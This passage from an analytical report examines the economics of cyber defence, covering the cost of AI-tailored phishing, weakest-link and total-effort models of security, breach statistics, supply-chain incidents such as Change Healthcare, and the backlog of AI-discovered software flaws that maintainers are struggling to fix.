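| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | one text for all | near zero |
| Generic, written by hand | 4.1% | one text for all | near zero |
| Tailored by AI | 10.0% | under $0.03 | about $0.30 |
| Tailored by hand | 24.2% | 7 minutes | about 29 minutes |

The human expert was still much better per email. But if that expert's time is worth $30 an hour, a click costs about $14.50 by hand and $0.30 by machine.

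Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the web search had found nothing, while all the tailored ones went to employees with some public information. Among the 600 employees who had public information but received a generic email, the click rate averaged about 6 percent, ranging from 3.3 to 7.6 percent by subgroup. Compared with that group, tailoring less than doubled the click rate. The university had also warned its staff to expect fake phishing, which should have lowered click rates, and set its spam filter to let the emails through, which should have raised them.

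Other studies also found that tailoring helps, but they differ on how much. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) got clicks from 54 percent of recipients with fully automated emails, the same as with emails by human experts, but they had only 101 participants across four groups. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails that contained up to four levels of detail about their own jobs. Each extra level raised by 28 percent the odds that a participant would choose to open the link, even though participants knew the emails were fake. Wrong or vague details made them more suspicious. More data about a person doesn't always help the attacker. Among employees who received AI-tailored emails in the university study,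 those with the most public information clicked about half as often as the rest.

Even with a modest effect on clicks, the lower cost per attempt is enough to remove the protection people used to get from one another. At $3.50 per attempt, the cost of seven minutes of the expert's time, an attack on a million people needs 1,750 victims to break even, so it fails when only 1,000 are vulnerable. At $0.03 per attempt, the attack costs $30,000 and needs only 15 victims. Of the 1,000 vulnerable people, 986 would have to fix their weakness before the other 14 were safe. AI-tailored phishing still isn't scalable in Herley's sense, because each email costs as much as the last, but at $0.03 per email this makes little difference to the attacker.

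The structure that replaces total effort depends on who suffers from a breach. If each victim bears only their own loss, each person is now about as safe as their own defenses make them and can gain little by free-riding on others. If the targets share a network and a breach of one account exposes them all, defense becomes a weakest-link problem. In an office of 20 people who each click 6 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that somebody clicks is 71 percent. At 10 percent each, it is 88 percent. In an office of 200, a click is practically certain at either rate, so cheap tailoring changes less for a large organization, which already had to assume that somebody would click.

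The same reasoning applies to software. Attackers have preferred programs with many users because finding a flaw takes a lot of work and each user is a possible victim. Obscurity has therefore helped protect the owners of less popular software without any effort on their part. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that AI could make it worthwhile to attack programs with only a few hundred users.

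An attacker who gets a click must still turn the stolen access into money, however, and AI has not obviously made that easier. As Herley notes, banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief needs "money mules", people who receive a stolen payment and send it on in an irreversible form. A thief can use each mule for only one or two transfers. If a gang can cash out only 100 accounts a month, it gains little from breaking into 10,000. Cheap attacks then increase the number of people whose accounts a thief can get into much more than the number who lose money.

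### When it pays to wait for an attack

Closing every route in advance can be wasteful, even for an organization that can no longer count on being overlooked. The security economists Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore show this in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), which models one defender facing 25 possible threats over many rounds. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest threat that is still open, if doing so is profitable, and the defender can respond by closing it. With the model's standard settings, a defender who knows exactly what each threat costs the attacker does best to put 11 defenses in place at the start.

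Invented figures show how such a number can arise. Suppose the cheapest of 25 attack routes costs $15,000, each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last, and a success is worth $25,500. The first 11 routes cost up to $25,000 and are profitable, but the twelfth costs $26,000. Closing the first 11 stops the attacker completely, so closing the other 14 would be a waste.

Usually the defender doesn't know the order. Suppose it knows that 11 of the 25 routes are profitable to attack, but not which ones, and each defense costs 1 unit. Closing every route costs 25 units. If the defender instead waits for attacks to reveal the profitable routes and closes each one afterward, it pays for 11 defenses and 11 losses. Waiting is cheaper if a successful attack costs the defender less than 14/11, or about 1.27 units. Böhme and Moore conclude that spending little on security can be rational even when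 good defenses are available and don't depend on anyone else.

If the chance that an attacker will eventually use a single route is p, closing that route in advance is worthwhile when the loss from an attack is more than (1 − p)/p times the cost of the defense. That multiple is 1.27 when the chance is 44 percent (11 out of 25) and 99 when it is 1 percent, so a shop can reasonably leave many unlikely routes open.

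When a single failure is catastrophic, the same rule leads to the opposite conclusion. If the loss is a million times the cost of the defense, the defender should close any route with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of use. Waiting also works only if the defender survives the attack and can learn from it, and closing the route after a pathogen's first release won't stop a pandemic. Learning is still valuable, but it has to come from something less harmful than a successful attack, such as failed attempts or hired testers.

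The attacker's speed matters even when no single loss is catastrophic. In the example, the attacker succeeds once on each route before the defender closes it. If automated attacks succeed five times before the defender reacts, waiting is cheaper only when each success costs less than about 0.25 units. Faster attacks therefore strengthen the case for preparing in advance, unless defenders can also speed up their repairs.

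### Staying ahead of the neighbors

Böhme and Moore's attacker has only one defender to attack. With several, an attacker who finds one too difficult can move on to the next. Grossklags and colleagues study this in their weakest-target game, and they also let defenders reduce the damage instead of preventing it. Each defender's payoff is

M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − b·e − c·s

Here M is the defender's starting wealth, p the chance of an attack and L the loss if it succeeds. The defender chooses a level of protection e and a level of self-insurance s, each from 0 to 1, at unit costs b and c. Self-insurance is anything that reduces the defender's own loss regardless of what others do, such as keeping backups. H is the protection that results from everyone's choices.

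Under weakest link, the option to insure makes cooperation more fragile. Suppose the expected loss pL is 10, full protection costs 4 and full insurance costs 6. If everybody protects fully, each pays 4, which is the best outcome. But if the least protected defender falls below two-thirds of full protection, the others do better to insure instead. Grossklags and colleagues find that in a large group, the slightest rumor of a defection is enough to make everyone switch to insurance.

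In the weakest-target game, where the attack on the least protected defender always succeeds, no set of fixed choices is stable. The least protected defender wants to move slightly above the next lowest, who then wants to do the same, until protection costs so much that a defender does better by dropping it to zero and insuring. In the only equilibrium, defenders choose at random, with probabilities that leave nobody with a better option.

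Suppose there are ten defenders, the expected loss is again 10, full insurance costs 6 and full protection costs 8. In equilibrium each defender expects to pay 6 in total, because full insurance is always available at that price and no other choice does better. The group's total of 60 consists of about 51 for protection, 3 for insurance and 6 in uninsured losses. A planner could insure one defender, leave it unprotected, and have the other nine buy a tiny amount of protection. The attacker would target the unprotected defender, and the group would pay little more than 6. Nearly all the equilibrium spending on protection therefore comes from defenders competing not to be the least protected.

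Defenders can overspend even if protection works. In a second version of the game, an attack on a fully protected defender fails. If protection costs 4 and insurance costs 6, all ten defenders protect fully and pay a total of 40, although insuring one target would cost only 6. The planner would protect everyone only if that cost less than insuring the one target.

A real group could compensate the member it sacrifices, or replace that member with a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. For mass attacks, Herley similarly suggests fake bank accounts that waste the attacker's effort. Such decoys lose some of their value as attempts get cheaper, since an attacker who pays three cents for a failure can afford many failures. The planner's solution also works only if insurance covers the whole loss. Leaving the sacrificed target unprotected is a poor choice if a break-in there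 harms the public, as a theft from a laboratory might.

Displacement causes the overspending. Suppose a company can spend 60 to cut its expected losses by 100. It will do so whether the attack disappears or moves to another company. If 70 of the 100 reappears as losses at other companies, society has spent 60 to save 30. The spending is worthwhile for society as a whole only if less than 40 percent of the harm moves. The share that moves in practice has to be measured, and it can differ between kinds of attack.

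When an attacker targets people en masse, each person who becomes harder to fool lowers the average return and makes the attack less likely for everyone, so people spend too little on protection. When the attacker compares targets first, each person who becomes harder to fool makes somebody else the better target, so people may spend too much. Part of the difference is whether the attacker can see a defense in advance. A visible defense diverts attackers to other people, while one they discover only after putting resources into an attempt lowers the return on attacking anyone.

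### Private defenses and shared warnings

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies this reasoning to an arms race in which both sides use AI. The attacker targets the defender with the highest expected value, meaning the chance of a breach times what it would bring in. This need not be the least protected defender. A bank with a 2 percent chance of losing $10 million is worth $200,000 to an attacker, while a shop with a 60 percent chance of losing $50,000 is worth $30,000. Improving the shop's defenses would not protect the bank, which would remain the better target even if its risk were halved.

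Bono argues that such an attacker leads companies to spend too much on their own defenses, because part of the return comes from sending attackers elsewhere. They also spend too little on pooling the signs of attack they each see, because shared warnings are a public good. If sharing a warning costs a company 3 and saves each of ten companies, including itself, 1, the group gains 7 overall, but the company that shares it loses 2.

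The formal model behind this has only one defender. That defender has N entry points, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and a fixed capacity for analyzing warnings, which it spreads evenly over them. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also wears down whatever AI defenses the defender has installed. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount. Before either side has invested, the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI relative to one more unit of the defender's is

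R = αN / (k(1 + γ(N − 1)))

In this formula, α measures how much AI strengthens attacks, and k how effective the defender's AI is with its full capacity for analysis. The share of a warning at one entry point that also helps at the others is γ. A value of R below 1 favors the defender. With α = 1 and k = 2, R takes these values:

| Entry points | No sharing (γ = 0) | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
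|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Bono proves that with full sharing R doesn't depend on the number of entry points, and describes the attacker's advantage from having more of them as "completely neutralized". That is true of R, but the overall risk of a breach still rises with the number of entry points, because the attacker needs only one to fail. Full sharing keeps each entry point as well defended as a single one would be, but if each has a 5 percent chance of a breach, a defender with ten has a 40 percent chance of at least one.

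Bono also proves, under stated conditions, that the arms race has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, and that if the equilibrium is unique, the two sides settle there wherever they start. All of this concerns a single defender. Bono argues for the claims about overspending and underspending among many defenders, but says they are not derived from an equilibrium with many defenders.

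The claim about overspending has more support than the claim about shared warnings. Grossklags and colleagues prove overspending in a simpler game, and Bono cites a network model by Acemoglu and colleagues with the same beggar-thy-neighbor logic, so the first claim doesn't rest on Bono's model alone. The claim about shared warnings applies a result about entry points within one company to separate companies, then adds the usual theory of public goods. It is plausible, but competitors may share warnings more slowly than departments do and may find each other's warnings less useful. Some campaigns are also visible only when many companies report what they see. Sharing those warnings is a total-effort problem, which one well-funded company can't solve alone.

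## What do breach data show about where defenses fail?

Suppose an auditor scores two companies from 0 to 10 on each of ten defenses, such as patching, login checks and backups. The first company gets 9 on nine of them and 1 on the last, for an average of 8.2. The second gets 5 on all ten. The first should suffer more breaches if security depends only on the weakest defense, while the second should suffer more if it depends on the sum of all ten, as under total effort.

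With scores for many companies, a researcher could test both predictions at once by estimating

chance of a breach = a + b × (average score) + c × (lowest score)

Under total effort, b should be negative and c close to zero. Under weakest link, b should be close to zero and c negative. If both are negative, the answer is somewhere between the two models. Companies with high averages tend to have few bad gaps, so the two scores are correlated, and separating their effects takes a large sample. The sample also has to include companies that had no breach.

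Most breach statistics leave out the companies that weren't breached. An investigator who works backward from the damage will usually find a hole, whether or not the defense is a weakest-link problem. Suppose 700 of 1,000 companies run software with a known flaw, and attackers breach 100 of the 1,000 in a year. If 70 of the 100 victims had the flaw, the breach rate is 10 percent both with and without it, even though most victims had it. If 95 of the victims had the flaw, the breach rate is 13.6 percent with it and 1.7 percent without it, so the flaw clearly matters. Even that difference wouldn't prove that the defense is a weakest-link problem, because closing a dangerous hole also helps when security depends on total effort.

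### What investigators find after a breach

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is the best-known list of this kind and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025. Nearly a hundred contributors supplied the cases, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. "Known exploited flaws" in the table are those listed in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have already used.

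| Measure | Previous report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with misused login details | 22% | 13% |
| Breaches that involved a third party | 30% | 48% |
| Known exploited flaws that organizations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Known exploited flaws that they left entirely unfixed | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
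| Median number of such flaws to fix per organization | 11 | 16 |

The figures for how breaches began exclude those caused by mistakes or by insiders.

In the 2026 report, organizations had fully fixed 26 percent of the known exploited flaws and had not fixed 16 percent at all, which leaves 58 percent partly fixed. In those cases, they had repaired some copies of the faulty program but not others. Repairing nine copies out of ten gives a company most of the possible protection if security depends on total effort, but almost none if it depends on the weakest link and the attacker can find the tenth copy.

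The patching rate declined even though defenders made more early repairs. In 2025 they repaired 63.7 million instances of these flaws before CISA had listed them, 30 percent more than the year before. But the total number of instances in the same dataset grew from 296 million to 527 million, so the share repaired early fell from 17 to 12 percent. In each of the four years that Verizon compares, 60 to 70 percent of the flaws were still open a week after detection.

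Nearly every organization has at least one open flaw, but many avoid a breach, partly because attackers have limited capacity too. Once attackers stop using a flaw, the chance that they will use it again within the next month falls by about half after 30 days without use, by half again at 90 days, and by half again at around nine months. Verizon suggests that attackers can build and run only a limited number of exploits at a time, and warns that AI could remove this limit. For now, an organization's most dangerous flaw is often one that attackers are currently using, even if another seems more severe.

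Some year-to-year changes may come from the sample. According to SecurityWeek, the previous year's sample had 12,195 breaches. The sample has since nearly doubled, partly because Verizon expanded its bulk collection of cases from ransomware gangs' activity and large public extortion campaigns. The third-party figure also includes flaws in a vendor's product, so many breaches count toward both the 48 percent and the 31 percent. Part of the fall in misused login details comes from a new category for attackers who talk their way in with an invented story. Without that category, the figure for misused login details would have been 16 percent.

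Attackers used stolen or guessed login details at some point in 39 percent of breaches, three times the share that began that way. A second login check could therefore stop many attacks that start with a software flaw.

Verizon worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to study 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious hacking. The median user sought help with 15 techniques. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique that is rare in known malware. Phishing made up 44 percent of the AI-assisted methods for getting into systems, yet the share of breaches that began with phishing stayed at 16 percent. AI-written emails had therefore not made phishing a larger share of breaches, although the number of phishing breaches may still have grown.

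Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that these data predate the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The figures are best read as a baseline from just before the models with the strongest hacking abilities came out.

### Comparing companies with and without incidents

The strongest study that includes companies without incidents is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023), which used a mandatory official survey of businesses in Israel. It covers the 993 companies that knew about a 2017 government security directive. Each company reported which of 20 security controls it used, and 46 percent reported having to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months.

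Each additional security control was associated with a 2.3-point higher chance of an incident, even after adjusting for company size, industry and internet use. The likely reason is that companies buy protection after an attack, or because they know they are attractive targets. To get around this, the researchers looked for an instrument, which is something that leads companies to adopt controls but doesn't affect attacks in any other way. They chose whether a company had fully implemented the directive.

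With this correction, each additional control lowered the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. Having all six of the most basic controls lowered it by 38 points. The six are a strong password policy, up-to-date software, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. For large companies with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services, having all six cut the estimated chance from 80 to 42 percent.

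The two measures correspond to the two structures, since the number of controls is a sum, whereas a company fails the "all six" measure if it has even one gap. The study can't show which measure explains the drop in incidents, because both results come from the same comparison and a single instrument can't separate two causes. The estimates imply that companies that implemented the directive were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have an incident than similar companies that didn't. They also had 1.24 more controls on average and were 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic ones. Dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives 4.7 points per control, and dividing it by 0.154 gives 38 points for the full set.

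One comparison weakly supports the weakest-link view. Among companies with all six basic controls, 47 percent of those that had implemented the directive reported an incident, compared with 65 percent of those that hadn't. Among companies missing at least one control, the figures were 38 and 41 percent. This pattern would appear if the extra care of implementing the directive did little for companies that still lacked a basic control. But Gandal and colleagues explain it differently, suggesting that many companies in the 65 percent group probably completed the set of controls only after an attack.

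It is plausible that controls help at all, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the full set of controls runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. The survey counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones. Companies that follow a 140-page directive may also train their staff better or set up their systems more carefully, in which case the estimate for the listed controls includes the effects of that other work.

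*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the timing problem by looking at which security products companies had before they were attacked. The study matched each of 102 US organizations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with an unattacked one of similar size in the same industry. In 2018, the future victims had products in an average of 1.31 of four core categories of security software, compared with 1.41 for the others. None of the study's four measures of security differed significantly between the groups.

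This result seems to count against total effort, since the victims had about as much protection as everyone else. But the sample is so small that the study could have missed a difference even if victims had covered a quarter fewer core categories. The inventory also records only whether a company has a product somewhere, not whether it protects every machine. A company with a firewall at 99 sites and none at the hundredth counts as covered, so the data don't show the kind of gap that matters most under weakest link.

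By 2022, the victims had raised their coverage of the core categories to 1.91, compared with 1.37 for the others. Their total number of security products didn't grow significantly faster than the others', so they seem to have added missing kinds of protection instead of simply buying more products. A company would do this if it believed that a gap had let the attackers in. These additions also help explain why victims surveyed after an attack can look better protected than companies that escaped.

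Bitsight's *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023), which uses an overall security score, finds a strong relationship between the quality of a company's security practices and its chance of a reported incident. Bitsight sells security ratings, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding agrees with the Israeli study. Neither result favors total effort over weakest link, however, because companies with better overall practices probably also have fewer bad gaps. Deciding between the two would take a study that measures both overall practices and bad gaps and puts them in the same regression, as in the auditor's example.

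### One gap at a shared supplier

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes insurance claims and payments between US insurers and medical providers. UnitedHealth required multifactor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password, throughout the company, but one remote-access portal didn't have it. Change Healthcare would probably still have done well in an inventory of security products. Its experts had published articles in 2022 urging the industry to improve its security, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024).

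On February 12, 2024, intruders used stolen login details to enter through that portal, and nine days later they launched ransomware. The attack disrupted claims processing, payments to providers and verification of patients' insurance for months, Cybersecurity Dive reported. It also put the data of perhaps one in three Americans at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the Senate that the company was still trying to understand why the server had lacked the extra login check.

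Inside Change Healthcare, security was close to a pure weakest-link problem, because good protection elsewhere didn't make up for one open portal. The structure was different for the hospitals and clinics that depended on the company. UnitedHealth disconnected Change from other networks as soon as it discovered the attack, and Witty testified that the infection didn't spread (Report on Patient Privacy, 2024). The providers suffered because they lost a service they needed, and keeping that service running depended on Change's security. Better security at a hospital wouldn't have kept its claims moving, and a careless clinic couldn't have stopped everyone's payments.

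A hospital can protect itself against such a failure by arranging a second supplier. If each supplier has an independent 5 percent chance of an outage in a year, the chance that both are down at once is at most 0.25 percent. But if both hold the patients' records, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak rises from 5 percent to 9.75 percent. The backup makes the service more reliable but the data less secure, because the hospital can process claims with one working supplier, while the records stay secret only if neither supplier leaks them.

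Like a list of breaches, a single case leaves out companies that had a similar gap but were not breached, and there are probably many of them. In one dataset that Verizon examined, 37 percent of organizations had an administrator account without multifactor authentication on a cloud service. Only 23 percent of suppliers had completely fixed missing or faulty multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. Half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months.

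The figure was much lower for Snowflake, a data storage service whose customers had suffered a widely reported series of thefts from their accounts. Only 14 percent of organizations had a Snowflake administrator account without the extra check. Verizon takes this to mean that most customers had learned from the thefts. If so, organizations close a gap after a visible attack but leave similar ones open elsewhere, much like the defenders in Böhme and Moore's model who wait for attacks to reveal which routes need closing.

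### Who can fix the gap

A supplier that serves many customers can also raise their protection at once. In shared web hosting, a provider runs many customers' websites on the same servers. The customers choose much of their own software, but the provider controls the underlying system and often its updates. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues set out to measure how much of the security depends on the provider and how much on the customers.

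The researchers collected 15 indicators of security and patching from 442,684 domains at 1,259 providers and reduced them to four broad factors. Providers significantly influenced two of the four, the security of the web infrastructure and the security of applications such as the programs customers use to publish their sites. They then compared the factors with the amount of phishing and malware at each provider, adjusting for the provider's size. A provider that moved from the worst tenth to the best tenth in application security would be expected to have a quarter as many phishing incidents.

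This result fits a total-effort model better than a weakest-link one. Customers of shared hosting have restricted privileges, so an attacker who takes over one site doesn't automatically control the others on the same server. The harm at a provider is therefore roughly the sum of the harm at each site, which makes average security a sensible predictor. But the four factors together explain only 10 to 19 percent of the variation in abuse between providers. The rest may come from attackers' preferences, weaknesses the indicators miss, or chance.

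The study measures associations, so its results may partly reflect better providers attracting more careful customers. Its evidence that providers influence their customers' software is still useful, because it identifies a party that can improve thousands of sites at once. Relying on site owners to update would require thousands of separate decisions, and many owners may not know their software is out of date.

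### Where phishers go when a site disappears

A hosting provider that removes a phishing site protects the public only if the phisher doesn't open another one elsewhere. In *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), Moore and Clayton tracked how long fraudulent bank sites stayed online. Ordinary sites lasted about 62 hours on average, though half were gone within about 20 hours. Removal reduced the harm but was too slow to prevent it, because many victims enter their passwords soon after an email arrives.

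One group, known as the rock-phish gang, prepared for removals by pointing its web addresses at a pool of hijacked computers, each of which passed visitors on to a hidden server. When a hosting provider disconnected one of the computers, the others kept the site running. The gang's web addresses survived for about 95 hours on average. A provider that acted quickly therefore did little to protect the public unless all the others also acted quickly.

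To stop such a site through the hosts, defenders must remove every computer in the pool, so the site stays up until the slowest provider acts. The registrar that sold the web address can stop the site alone by suspending the address. This makes the site a weakest-link problem for the hosting providers but close to a best-shot problem for anyone who can act on the address. However, a phisher can buy a new address from another registrar, so the problem returns if even one registrar is slow or careless.

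Phishers seem to go elsewhere when a convenient source of domains closes. Freenom was popular with phishers because it gave domains away, and after its decline they turned to cheap domains with newer endings. The share of phishing domains with these endings rose from 25 to 42 percent in a year.

That increase doesn't prove that all the activity moved. Suppose 25,000 of 100,000 phishing domains have newer endings, and closing another source eliminates 40,000 of the rest. The newer endings now account for 25,000 of 60,000, or 42 percent, although no phisher has moved. The number of attacks is more informative than the share. Over the same period, the number of phishing sites on subdomains, which are addresses that a service hands out under its own name, rose by 51 percent to more than 450,000. So at least some phishing grew where it was still easy, but we can't tell from either figure what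 proportion moved, and we would need to know that to decide whether closing a source was worthwhile.

### The payment bottleneck in spam

Someone selling products through spam needs a way to reach inboxes, a web address, a server, a way to take payment and a supplier to ship the goods. Losing any one of these stops the sale, so defenders do best to target the one with the fewest substitutes, if they can act on it.

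Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues mapped this whole chain in *Click Trajectories* in 2011. They studied three months of spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software, then placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks received the money. Web addresses and servers were easy to replace, but payment was not, because three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled it for 95 percent of the spam they studied.

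The difference in replacement time matters as much as the small number of banks. A new web address takes minutes to buy, whereas Levchenko and colleagues explain that a new merchant account can take days or weeks to open. If a gang earns $10,000 a day, it loses about $420 in sales during an hour spent replacing an address, and $140,000 during two weeks without a way to take payment. The gang can replace either the address or the account, but only the loss from replacing the account is large enough to threaten the business.

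This is the clearest evidence here of something close to a best-shot problem. A card network that cuts off the right accounts can protect people whose email filters and computers are poor, and it doesn't need every hosting provider to cooperate. It does need to keep watching, because defense becomes a weakest-link problem again if other banks readily accept the same customers. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. The study measured how concentrated payments were but didn't measure the effect of cutting them off.

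The bottleneck also exists only for criminals who sell to willing customers by card. Most of the test purchases that went through led to a delivery, so these sellers were running real, though illegal, businesses that depended on banks. A ransomware gang that takes cryptocurrency can avoid those banks, and a government that hacks for information doesn't need to collect a payment.

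## Which parts of defense against AI-enabled hacking depend on the weakest link?

Ransomware gangs often break into a victim's network through a flaw that already has a fix. In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw in it. The credit agency Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers entered through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) treat the case as typical of organizations that adopt defenses late.

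Someone had found the Struts flaw, someone else had written the fix, and Equifax had installed it almost everywhere. Different people are responsible for each of these stages, and their efforts combine differently:

| Stage | Who has to act | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one particular flaw | Any one finder, who can warn everybody | Best shot |
| Finding all the flaws in a program | Many finders | Between best shot and total effort |
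| Writing the fix | The program's maintainers | Best shot, but with the provider already decided |
| Passing the fix on | Every supplier between the maintainers and the user | Weakest link |
| Installing the fix | Each user | Weakest link if users share a network, supplier or data |

### Finding flaws

When someone reports a flaw to the people who maintain a program, that single report can end up protecting every user. A second report of the same flaw adds nothing, but different people find different flaws. If two teams independently find 60 of a program's 100 flaws each, they find about 84 between them.

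AI has made the best finders of software flaws much better. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because it lacked strong enough safeguards against misuse. By the following month, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical in their own software. Several partners reported finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

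Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 90.6 percent as real flaws and 62.4 percent as serious ones. These percentages may not hold for the 16,817 candidates that the model did not rate as serious.

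By that point Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Across all severities, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and maintainers had fixed 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). For every 1,000 candidates, Anthropic had reported about 69 and maintainers had fixed about 4. Most candidates had not reached a maintainer because a person had to check each one first.

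Anthropic gives three reasons why maintainers had fixed so few. Many reports were still well within the 90 days that finders usually allow before they publish a flaw. Some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic may have missed some. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. If the 23,019 candidates were all real and spread evenly over 1,000 projects, each project would have about 23 to fix, and fixing them one at a time would take about 46 weeks.

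### How few fixes is too few?

The security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public record of these findings since the spring. Its figures for the fall come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

| | May 22 | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Recorded as fixed | 97 | 202 | 217 |

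The 217 fixes amount to 0.6 percent of the findings, which VulnCheck calls a "staggering failure". But maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about, and Anthropic deliberately holds many findings back. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the company considers how many reports a project already has before sending more.

A fairer test is to follow the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, whose 90-day deadlines had passed by late August. Even if all 202 fixes on record in September belonged to this group, maintainers had fixed only 13 percent of it. Murphy and Stone cite a figure of 96.9 percent from Google's Project Zero, which also looks for flaws in other people's software and sets a 90-day deadline (with a possible extension). They concluded in 2025 that the speed of writing fixes was not what left most systems insecure. That no longer seems true for open-source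 projects that receive AI findings in bulk.

Anthropic's record omits some fixes. VulnCheck counted 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in public catalogs and other sources, twice as many as the record lists as fixed. If all 442 had been fixed and belonged to the May group, the share would rise to 28 percent. The record also lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and other people may already have fixed some of those.

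Many of the partners' fixes don't appear in the record either. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than the record lists for all projects combined. Companies using another Anthropic tool with a less capable model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies working on their own code. A company that finds a flaw in its own program doesn't have to convince an outside maintainer that the flaw is real, or wait for a volunteer to have time to fix it.

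These replies make the level of fixing look better, but they do less to explain the trend. Between September and November, the record gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Anthropic updates the record in occasional batches, so the number of fixes may lag, but it adds findings in the same batches.

### Writing the fix

A good fix protects every user, so writing one resembles a best-shot problem. In Varian's version, the defender with the most to gain often does the work. In open source, the program's maintainer does it, and may be unpaid and have little at stake. Outsiders can draft a fix, but someone who knows the code still has to review and release it.

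In the hospital-and-clinic model, users can gain far more than they spend by sharing the maintainer's costs. Suppose a secure program is worth 2 to its only maintainer and 1,000 to its users combined, and each unit of effort costs the maintainer 1. The maintainer stops at ln 2, or about 0.69 units, where reliability is 0.50. If the users pay 90 percent of the cost of each unit, the maintainer continues to ln 20, or about 3.0 units, and reliability rises to 0.95. The users spend about 2.7 and gain about 450 from the added reliability.

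Paying for more searching instead could make things worse, because maintainers must also deal with mistaken reports. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the project had decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed 6 as minor ones, and not yet assessed the other 9. Its maintainers had judged about four reports for each flaw they confirmed. At the 90.6 percent rate from May, they would have judged only 1.1. Curl is a single project, so the rate may be very different elsewhere.

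Some maintainers have responded by temporarily halting their handling of security reports. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many projects written in the programming language JavaScript, did so from September 17 to October 6, 2026, citing volunteer burnout from a surge in AI-generated reports. The foundation is one of the bodies that issue entries in CVE, the main public catalog of software flaws. Writing from inside the team, Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that it had published 146 entries in 2026 by late October, compared with three in all of 2025. The catalog as a whole had more than doubled from the year before.

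The team watched for emergencies during the pause and saw none. September was still its busiest month so far, even though it closed after the 16th. The pause therefore seems to have done users little harm, but one quiet three-week period is weak evidence that the next will be quiet too. A second pause will run from December 18 to January 4. The foundation has also started a program, paid for by industry, to fund rewards for finders, coordination of reports, and support for maintainers.

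A product that combines code from many projects depends on all of their maintainers. If it uses 50 components and one has a serious flaw that its only volunteer has no time to fix, the maintainers of the other 49 can't make up for it. The shortage of maintainers is therefore a weakest-link problem for whoever builds the product, even though each fix is a best-shot good.

### When discovery outruns repair

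Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models the backlog of known flaws as a queue. In a simplified notation, the backlog B changes at the rate

dB/dt = θ·k·λ·U − min(B, μ)

Here U is the number of undiscovered flaws, and λ is the share of them that people find each month without AI. The factor k measures how much AI speeds up discovery, θ is the share of findings worth fixing, and μ is the most fixes the team can make in a month. The backlog grows whenever more than μ findings worth fixing arrive in a month.

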